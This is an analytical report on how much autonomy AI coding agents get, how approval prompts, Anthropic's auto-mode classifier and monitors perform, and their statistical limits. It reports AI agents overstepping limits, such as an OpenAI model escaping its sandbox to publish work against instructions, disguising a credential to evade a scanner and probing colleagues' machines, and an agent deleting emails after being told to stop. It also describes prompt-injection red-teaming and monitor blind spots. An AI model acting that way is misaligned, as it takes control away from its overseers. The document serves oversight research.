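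The most common recorded reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue by themselves. These reasons have little to do with danger. A 9% interruption rate shows that people are paying some attention, but it doesn't measure how many would notice a command aimed at the wrong database.

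Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. It is unknown whether Claude stops at the right moments.

### Labels written by a model

The other half of Anthropic's study covers 998,481 tool calls through the public API, the interface that other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. The company could not reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it examined each call individually. It used a Claude model to judge whether a person was involved, whether there were safeguards and whether the action could be undone. The model was given the call and its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

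Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while independent cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The points on the scale had no fixed criteria, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing groups of actions.

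According to these labels, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, including 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Actions that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of all actions.

In a set of labels that Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. It might do so, for example, when a transcript contains a customer's message that the agent is only sorting. Anthropic therefore treats its figures on human involvement as upper bounds.

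The 73% could also understate human involvement. If an agent drafts a refund that a clerk at the customer's company reviews before any money moves, the API traffic would show only the draft, so the call could look unsupervised. The 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the traffic, and the share of actions that somebody eventually reviews could be higher or lower.

Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data to check doubtful cases. They could not tell whether an agent's financial trades were real, and they believe many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that edits files 200 times to finish a job is a hundred times as likely to appear in the sample as one that finishes in two calls.

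#### Why 27% of 0.8% is the wrong answer

An operator or a regulator would most want to know how often agents do something irreversible with nobody involved, but the published shares alone aren't enough to work this out. A person is involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of calls are irreversible. Multiplying the remaining 27% by 0.8% gives about 0.22%, or some 2,200 calls in the sample, but this assumes that irreversible calls are as likely as others to involve a person.

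That calculation assumes that people are absent from irreversible actions exactly as often as from all the others. The correct formula is

P(irreversible and no person) = P(irreversible) × P(no person | irreversible),

and the published shares do not include the last term. If companies require approval for everything that cannot be undone, it is close to zero. If most of the irreversible actions are automatic emails, it could be close to one. The shares are compatible with anything from no unsupervised irreversible calls to about 8,000, which would be all of them.

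Labelling errors matter more for the 0.8% than for the 73% because the 0.8% covers so few calls. If Claude wrongly marked one in every 200 reversible calls as irreversible, it would add about 5,000 false entries, more than half of the calls marked irreversible. Claude could also mark irreversible calls as reversible. Whether deleting the retailer's customer table is reversible, for example, depends on whether there is a backup, and a model that sees only the call may be unable to tell.

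Even the share of irreversible actions that had a person involved would not show how many were supervised, since "a person involved" can mean someone who wrote the opening request and then left. A person supervises an irreversible action only if they are in a position to stop it.

### Usage data since February 2026

Later studies suggest that people delegate larger pieces of work than they did in 2025, although each study measures this differently. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. That average is close to the ten-step limit in the survey of builders, but Claude Code can go well beyond it.

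The same analysis used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it also made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when users kept control of execution.

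A two-minute run can be more independent than an hour-long one, so running time alone does not show how much autonomy an agent has. These figures exclude non-interactive use, where a program starts the agent and no person is in the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that such use is a substantial share of activity, and agents are probably supervised least there.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found in OpenAI's data on Codex that more than 10% of users manage at least three agents simultaneously at some point each week. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and two are academics who were paid contractors. When an engineer runs three agents at once for 20 minutes each, they appear in the record as three ordinary turns, but each agent gets on average at most a third of the engineer's attention.

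Users are also giving Codex bigger tasks. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. A model estimated these human working times, which don't measure how long Codex ran or whether it succeeded.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck 2026), an August 2026 article on Anthropic's product site, reported that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. By then, Anthropic had replaced approval prompts with automatic checks as the default. Removing most of the prompts lengthens the time between them even if the model and the tasks stay the same, so the ninefold increase mainly reflects the change in permissions. The February study did not list approval prompts among the events that end a turn, so the increase does not imply that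 the median turn has grown from 45 seconds to nearly seven minutes.

An engineer at Nuro, a Vorwerck customer that develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m., and the engineer found three proposed code changes in the morning. This is a vendor's success story, and it gives no count of the nights that produced nothing useful.

#### A check from outside the vendors

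The most useful independent data come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford collection of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions with coding agents and records which lines of the final code came from the agent. They chose to share their work publicly, so they are probably more enthusiastic than most users. About 69% of the data come from Claude Code.

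Running times and interruption rates are close to Anthropic's figures. The 99.9th percentile turn lasts almost an hour, and users interrupt 4.5% of turns. The similarity makes it less likely that Anthropic's figures are an artefact of its methods, although much of the evidence concerns the same product. Baumann and colleagues describe agents as rarely stopping to ask for clarification. This can be consistent with Anthropic's finding, since an agent could ask more often than people interrupt it and still ask in only a small minority of turns.

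Unlike the vendors' studies, this one also measures how much of the agents' code ended up in the project. Users committed only 59.4% of it, meaning they saved it to the project's permanent record. In 45.7% of turns, users corrected the agent, rejected what it did or reported a failure.

### Could agents be trusted with more?

Anthropic concluded from its February study that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If this is right, companies lose useful work by supervising agents too closely, and agents could become much more independent without any new advance in AI.

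The length of the longest turns rose steadily. Anthropic argues that if running time depended only on capability, it would jump with each new model. The steady rise instead suggests that users were gradually learning to trust the tool, giving it bigger tasks or benefiting from product improvements. But the published curve is a seven-day average, and users switch to new models on different days, which could have smoothed out some of the jumps. A change in users' habits also doesn't by itself show that the extra freedom was justified.

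The second piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It is encouraging that results improved with less supervision. But new models came out during the same period, so staff may have intervened less because the agent had improved. In that case, the autonomy they gave it was keeping up with its abilities rather than lagging behind them.

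The third piece of evidence is a comparison between the 99.9th percentile turn, which was then about 42 minutes, and METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. As Anthropic itself points out, METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, whereas the 42 minutes are the time the agent ran. Coding agents can finish in minutes what takes a programmer hours or days, as the runs in *AgentTime* illustrate. An agent could therefore do work in a 42-minute turn that would take a person more than five hours, so the comparison cannot show whether there is a gap.

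Johnston and colleagues may offer better evidence that something other than capability limits how people use agents. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's staff generated across Codex and ChatGPT, but 63.3% for other organizations and 16.5% for individual users. If capability were the only limit, these shares should be similar wherever the same model is available. The researchers point to differences in access to files, skills, management and review. However, the shares measure how much people use an agent rather than how much autonomy they give it, and heavy users can still supervise closely.

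#### Capability is not reliability

The main objection to the overhang is that METR's five-hour figure is the task length at which a model fails half the time. A company might value an agent that sometimes completes five hours of work and still be unable to leave it alone with anything important. Failed attempts in METR's tests also have no real-world consequences.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on what a failure costs. Let *c* be the cost of supervising one task, *L* the loss from a failure, and *q* the probability of a failure that supervision would have prevented. Leaving the agent alone pays off on average only if

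*q* × *L* < *c*.

Suppose ten minutes of an engineer's time costs the retailer $15. If the agent generates test data in a sandbox and a failure means $30 of rework, the retailer can tolerate failures in up to half of the agent's tasks. If the agent works on the live customer database and a failure costs $30,000, the limit is 1 in 2,000 tasks. The retailer could therefore be giving the same agent far too little autonomy in the sandbox while giving it far too much in production.

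Data from real coding sessions give the objection some support. A model rated 87.5% of sessions in the Stanford collection at least 50 out of 100 for success, so agents are useful. But users discarded or rewrote much of the output, and their corrections may explain why so many sessions ended well. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, an automated scanner found 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per line as in code people wrote themselves. Users kept a larger share of the agent's code in these sessions (65.0%), which Baumann and colleagues warn could mean either better code or less scrutiny.

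Anthropic's later analysis is consistent with this. Among sessions led by users with at least intermediate expertise, 28% to 33% achieved "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests or committed work, while over 90% were at least partly successful. Many of the sessions without verified success may have gone well without leaving such evidence, but an operator needs it to decide whether to stop supervising.

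The overhang is most plausible where software can check the result and a failure is easy to undo. Nuro's overnight agents try to improve a measurable score and submit their work as proposals that a person can reject. For such tasks, a company could probably allow longer runs without much added risk, even if the agent often fails.

Experienced users already seem to draw this distinction. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he relies on automatic checks for much of his work but verifies each tool call by hand when a session can change production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does not let the agent approve its own emails and Slack messages. Both restrictions could still be reasonable with a more capable model, because a mistake would do just as much harm.

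## Whether human approval catches dangerous actions

A person can supervise an agent by approving each action, by reviewing a plan before the work starts, or by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. At the online retailer, an engineer who approves each action sees the command that deletes the customer table, but the command may not show which database it will run on. An engineer who reviews a plan approves "delete old test data" and may never see the command. An engineer who watches can interrupt a long job, but deleting a table can take less than a second.

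Telling an agent to stop doesn't always work either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who had instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking her, and continued after she told it to stop.

Claude Code users can combine these kinds of supervision. In plan mode, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page, Claude explores the code and proposes changes but normally cannot edit anything until the user approves the plan. The first option on the approval screen usually also switches the session to automatic checks, so the plan may be the last thing the user approves.

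### What users do with approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic figures published in August 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article from March, put the share at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them. It may well be right, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts, and users who reject 3% could still be approving every dangerous one.

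Users reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic sees as evidence that they examine plans more closely. A plan is easier to read than a shell command. But users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which lets them tell Claude what to change, so many of these rejections are probably requests for a different design and have little to do with danger.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in "bypass permissions" mode, which switches off nearly all checks. About 62% of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% approved an interpreter such as Python, and a Python script can delete files or send data just as a shell command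 can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports had both problems). For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever the script contains, and can't tell what that is from the prompt, however carefully they read it.

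### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model, called a permission classifier, checks proposed actions and allows or blocks them in place of a person. It checks most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, but not file reads or edits inside the project. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

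The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and withholds the files and web pages the agent has read because they could contain a prompt injection. Without this material, the classifier can't always determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to delete or made it up.

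A fast filter that errs towards blocking checks every action sent for review, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. In Anthropic's tests on a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full system missed 5.7%.

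In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant, so they should be better able than the classifier to notice when an action goes beyond it. Anthropic acknowledges in the March article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action.

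Companies that use auto mode can't easily tell how well it works from the number of blocks. Gusto found at least one in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is doing real work. False alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the chance of at least one false alarm among 26 of them is

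1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%.

### The approval experiment

Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers in an experiment where each tester faced one planted dangerous command. The testers worked in an environment set up for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the planted command did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). It caught 800 that the tester had approved, while testers caught six that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction:

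| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an action needed the consent of both the tester and the classifier, together they would have stopped 943 commands:

(137 + 800 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6%.

The person and the classifier together have a catch rate of 89.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points higher than the classifier alone (89.0%) but 76 points higher than the person alone.

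The person adds so little partly because testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some commands may have been harder for both people and the classifier to recognize as dangerous.

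Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline may reflect tiredness or habit, but testers who reach 50 prompts may also be the ones who approve quickly. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a November study of developers' habits, still lists as a hypothesis to test that people review less closely as requests accumulate.

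### Objections to the experiment

The testers would probably have caught more than 13.6% if their own data had been at stake. But low stakes don't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were just as low at the start of a session. Claude Code's users work on their own projects, and a quarter of their sessions still start with the checks off.

The planted command may also have been easier for the classifier to catch. In real accidents, the dangerous action often comes from the user's own request, as when an agent asked to delete test data also deletes the customer table. The 17% miss rate from March is for actions like these. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so that figure may be out of date, but the 89% doesn't replace it because it was measured on a different kind of command.

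A catch rate also means little without a count of false alarms, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused or how many harmless actions the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The 0.4% figure from March suggests that the classifier doesn't block everything, but that figure comes from different data and an earlier version of the classifier.

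Anthropic's interest in the result is partly commercial, because agents that run for hours without a person are easier to sell. Anthropic advertises in the same article that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and modest changes to the design would be unlikely to reverse a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%. But another group using different commands could find a gap of quite a different size.

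Yan's experiment is the closest independent comparison, and people did much better in it. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as purchases and emails. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model reviewed the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

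The standing rules blocked the least overreach by the agent, about 40% judging from Yan's counts. Having people approve each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more, or about 60%, and the model's review blocked 14.5 points more, or about 54%. The difference between human approval and the model's review is small for a sample of this size, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer one over the other.

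The difference from Anthropic's 13.6% is probably due largely to the tasks. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, all on everyday matters such as spending money, and more than a third were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command in a longer series of technical prompts. Dangerous actions are usually rare at work, so Anthropic's design is more realistic in that respect. Yan's study also used a model other than Anthropic's classifier to review actions.

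Together, the two experiments suggest that people's catch rate depends heavily on what they see and how often. If a more attentive reviewer caught 60% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the combined catch rate would rise to about 96%. This estimate is optimistic because the 60% comes from a much easier task, but it shows that the 0.6 points these testers added are not a limit on what reviewers could add.

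### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, would score about 7 for severity. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

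Neither percentage is the rate of serious harm among all sessions, because flagged sessions already looked suspicious and ordinary ones very likely contain far less harm. Anthropic also used only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis, and these may include few of the companies that guard their production systems most closely.

The selection could even create a gap between two equally dangerous modes. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. They also flag some harmless sessions, bringing the total flagged to 1,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode. Serious unrequested harm then appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual mode sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode might well have more harmless sessions flagged because its sessions run longer and contain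 more actions.

Users were also not randomly assigned to modes. Auto mode was a research preview from 24 March and became generally available on 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). People who used it in May and June had chosen it, or their company had, and they may have been more skilled or had different tasks. "Manual" sessions could also include commands that a user's own rules had approved in advance, so some of the harm may have happened without an approval prompt.

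Some of the possible biases would make auto mode look worse. Longer sessions give an agent more opportunities to do damage, and auto mode still had the lower share. The comparison, which comes from people working on real projects, therefore gives some support to the experiment's finding, but the retailer can't use it to work out how much safer auto mode would make its own agents.

### The outside evaluations

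Two other organizations tested auto mode at Anthropic's request or in cooperation with it. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks and failures into records of real coding sessions to see which the classifier would miss. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the ones it had missed, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of those it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across all the attacks, old and new, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

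These figures come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), confirms that the testing took place and that Anthropic acted on its recommendations, but gives no results. Neither account says who paid for it. Apollo sells an oversight product for AI agents and invites other developers to commission similar tests, so it has an interest in good relations with developers.

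Apollo's account is more useful on why such a classifier is hard to design. One difficulty is deciding when to block, because an agent might write a dangerous script hours before running it. Blocking the script when it is written will stop some harmless work, but waiting until it runs leaves fewer chances to catch it. Apollo also says that giving the classifier more context helps it judge an action but raises costs and creates more openings for prompt injection.

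Anthropic commissioned the other evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with that product's own automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

Auto mode's classifier had little room to lower the attack success rate in this test. Without it, and with permission checks bypassed, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. The Codex figures are better evidence that an automatic reviewer can help, since attacks there succeeded 19.03% of the time without one.

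The evaluation has other gaps. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to a web browser, so it did not test the safeguards in either company's browser extension. It tuned the attacks against an older Claude model rather than auto mode, while a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it succeeded. Running a scenario ten times does not add new attacks, and even if 4% of all such scenarios could defeat auto mode, a set of 72 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time the results appeared.

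Neither evaluation included people who approved or refused the same actions, so the claim that auto mode works better than human review rests on Anthropic's experiment and its comparison of flagged sessions. Willison accepts that constant approval prompts don't make people safe, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode let through and asks for more independent confirmation. Outside researchers have since reported successful attacks on auto mode, as Willison noted in late August.

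### Auto mode outside Claude Code

In an update on 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on individual and team plans. The update added no test results, and Anthropic notes that its August data apply only to Claude Code. By November, auto mode was also the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, except in organizations with settings for US health-privacy rules. If a program starts a run without setting a mode, the run begins in manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless the operator has arranged a way to grant it.

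People who use the other apps to manage email or documents may resemble Yan's participants more than they resemble professional testers. In Yan's study, review by a model did no better than approval by people, so the 76-point advantage from the coding experiment may not carry over to these apps. Assuming that it does would be especially risky because a misdirected email is harder to undo than a bad edit to a file under version control.

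### Asking people less often

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when the work involves high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its own experiment found that people miss 86% of dangerous commands. Choosing to check five database changes is different from responding to a fifty-first routine prompt, but no published experiment has measured how well engineers do when they choose to review a few changes to their own systems.

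Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a similar tool. According to Vorwerck, a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person through Slack. That person had a tenth as many requests to read, but would never see a dangerous action that the model mistook for a routine one.

Better approval prompts might also help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and the rules that apply, because individually harmless steps can add up to something forbidden. For example, if an agent reads a customer list and later uploads a file, someone who sees only the upload has little reason to refuse it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's actions, which makes it less important to catch every mistake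 in advance.

Operators can prohibit a few actions outright, so that nobody has to judge them case by case. Engineers at Nuro block recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it, and in Claude Code such a rule applies even when the other checks are off. Yan's participants rarely prohibited actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and people approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that got through. A "never" rule would have saved the retailer's live customer table, whereas an "ask" rule would have given the engineer one more prompt to approve. However, someone would have to lift the "never" rule if the retailer needed to delete a live table.

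## How developers monitor their own agents

If nobody stops a dangerous action in advance, the operator can still find it in the agent's record. A monitor is a system, usually another model, that reads this record and flags suspect behaviour for people to review. Unlike approval, most monitoring happens after the action. At the online retailer, a monitor might have alerted the engineer within minutes that the agent had deleted the customer table, which would have been early enough to stop the agent from doing more damage but too late to save the table.

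### Coverage, delay, recall and false alarms

Four quantities determine how useful a monitor is. Coverage is the share of the agents' activity that it reads. Delay is the time between an action and the alert. Recall is the share of bad behaviour in the monitored activity that the monitor flags. The fourth is how often it raises false alarms, which are alerts about something harmless.

If bad behaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, then

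share of bad behaviour caught = coverage × recall.

A monitor that reads everything but recognizes only 20% of bad behaviour catches no more than one that reads 20% and recognizes all of it. Companies can calculate coverage, the share of activity a monitor reads, from their logs. Recall, the share of bad behaviour it recognizes in what it reads, is much harder to measure because they would need to know about the cases it missed.

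False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions, and 1,000 of these contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90% of these 1,000 and flags 1% of harmless sessions would produce 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to read about 112 flagged sessions for every real case they found.

### OpenAI's coding agents

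According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), by March 2026 OpenAI had spent five months monitoring the coding agents its staff use and had checked tens of millions of trajectories, or records of an agent's run. The monitor, built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, reads the full conversation, including tool calls, their results and the agent's chain of thought (the working text a model writes before it acts or answers).

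The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic. The rest, mostly from custom or local set-ups, could still be up to 10,000 runs in every 10 million, and people who build their own set-ups may be more likely to give agents unusual access.

The monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, rates its severity and alerts staff to suspicious cases. If an interaction lasts seven hours, like the overnight run at Nuro, an action in the first hour could go unnoticed for more than six hours. OpenAI says a shorter delay would make the system more useful and could eventually let it check actions before they happen.

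About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, or roughly 46 a week. Many came from staff who were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Even if all the alerts were real, they would amount to at most about 1 in 10,000 trajectories. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which is for rare cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own aims.

The monitor mostly found agents that were too willing to work around restrictions to finish a user's task. One agent that was denied access tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI traced this partly to its own instructions to the agent, and rewording them made such incidents rarer but did not eliminate them. The monitor was useful here regardless of what share of cases it caught, because a company can fix a fault after seeing only some of them.

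### What zero alerts can show

The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. Let *p* be the true rate of the most serious misbehaviour, *r* the monitor's recall and *n* the number of monitored sessions. If sessions are independent of each other,

P(no alerts) = (1 − *r* × *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*n* × *r* × *p*).

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no alerts. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this limit is

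*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *r*).

For 10 million sessions, the low end of "tens of millions", the limits are:

| Recall | Upper limit on the true rate | Serious cases in 10 million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
| 50% | 6 in 10 million | 6 |
| 10% | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 1% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| Unknown | None | Unknown |

OpenAI's monitor belongs in the last row because the company acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. Monitoring more sessions would not solve this, because tripling them from 10 million to 30 million would divide every limit by three, and the limit at 1% recall would still be a hundred times the limit at 100%.

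Recall is also probably lowest for scheming, the behaviour that matters most, because a scheming agent would try to leave no traces. An agent that runs into an error and tries one workaround after another is much easier to spot. If the monitor and the agent run on similar models, they may also share blind spots. The monitor's misses would then not be independent, and it could overlook every instance of the same trick.

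#### Matching the employees' reports

OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor works well is that it flagged every interaction employees reported separately, along with others nobody had reported. This test probably overstates the monitor's recall, because employees don't report a random sample of incidents. They report the ones they notice, which are likely to be the easiest for a monitor to detect too.

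Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions, 100 of them obvious and 900 well hidden. The monitor flags all 100 obvious cases and 90 of the hidden ones. Employees report 40 of the obvious cases. The monitor has caught everything employees reported, but only 190 of the 1,000 cases overall, a recall of 19%.

The number of reports matters too, and Tarre doesn't give it. Even if the reports were a random sample, matching ten out of ten would only show with 95% confidence that recall was above 74%, because

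0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A better way to measure recall is to stage misbehaviour and see how much of it the monitor catches. OpenAI did this with an agent that tried to sabotage code changes, and OpenAI's latest monitor caught every attempt. But OpenAI notes several ways in which the test was easier for the monitor than real use.

### An agent that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused its staff's access to a model after it did things during limited internal use that tests before deployment had not revealed. The model could work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

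In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results from a public programming contest only on Slack, which the company uses for internal messages. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

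In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognize it. Because each step could look acceptable by itself, OpenAI built a monitor that judges the whole sequence as it unfolds. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. This makes monitoring more like approval, except that the user only has to decide when the monitor finds something suspicious. OpenAI also trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs.

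OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same action in each replay.

The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the misses, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, which did no harm because it timed out. In another, it explored other machines for no good reason and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. A company that rated actions by the harm they could have done might not call these two minor.

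OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. This is weaker evidence than the five months without a top-level alert, because it covers a shorter period and limited use. Under the new system, each false alarm also interrupts someone's work. OpenAI says it has been tuning the monitor to interrupt less without weakening the safeguards, but it does not give the false-alarm rate or recall from before and after the tuning.

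### Anthropic's samples

Anthropic reads some kinds of internal traffic in full and only samples others. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the rates from a report that the company published in August:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
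| Tool calls that might have a significant effect, from the most common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The fuller monitor also checks everything that the output-only monitor flags. About half of the text from agent software reaches the fuller monitor at some point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the same document. These shares can't be compared with OpenAI's 99.9%, which covers only coding agents and doesn't distinguish between partial and full reading.

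A 0.2% sample can still catch behaviour that an agent repeats. If Anthropic samples each call independently and an agent misbehaves in 500 calls, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

For a single destructive command, the chance is only 0.2%.

Anthropic's researchers review about 50 trajectories a week by hand, close to the average number of moderate alerts at OpenAI. Anthropic filters its alerts again to get down to that number. According to thezvi, this filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also removed most of the correct alerts in two of the tested cases.

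In the earlier example with 10 million sessions, a filter like this would reduce the 100,000 false alarms to about 540. If it also removed half of the 900 correct alerts, reviewers would have about 990 alerts, 450 of them real cases. They could read all of them, but the system's recall would drop from 90% to 45%.

#### Deleted jobs

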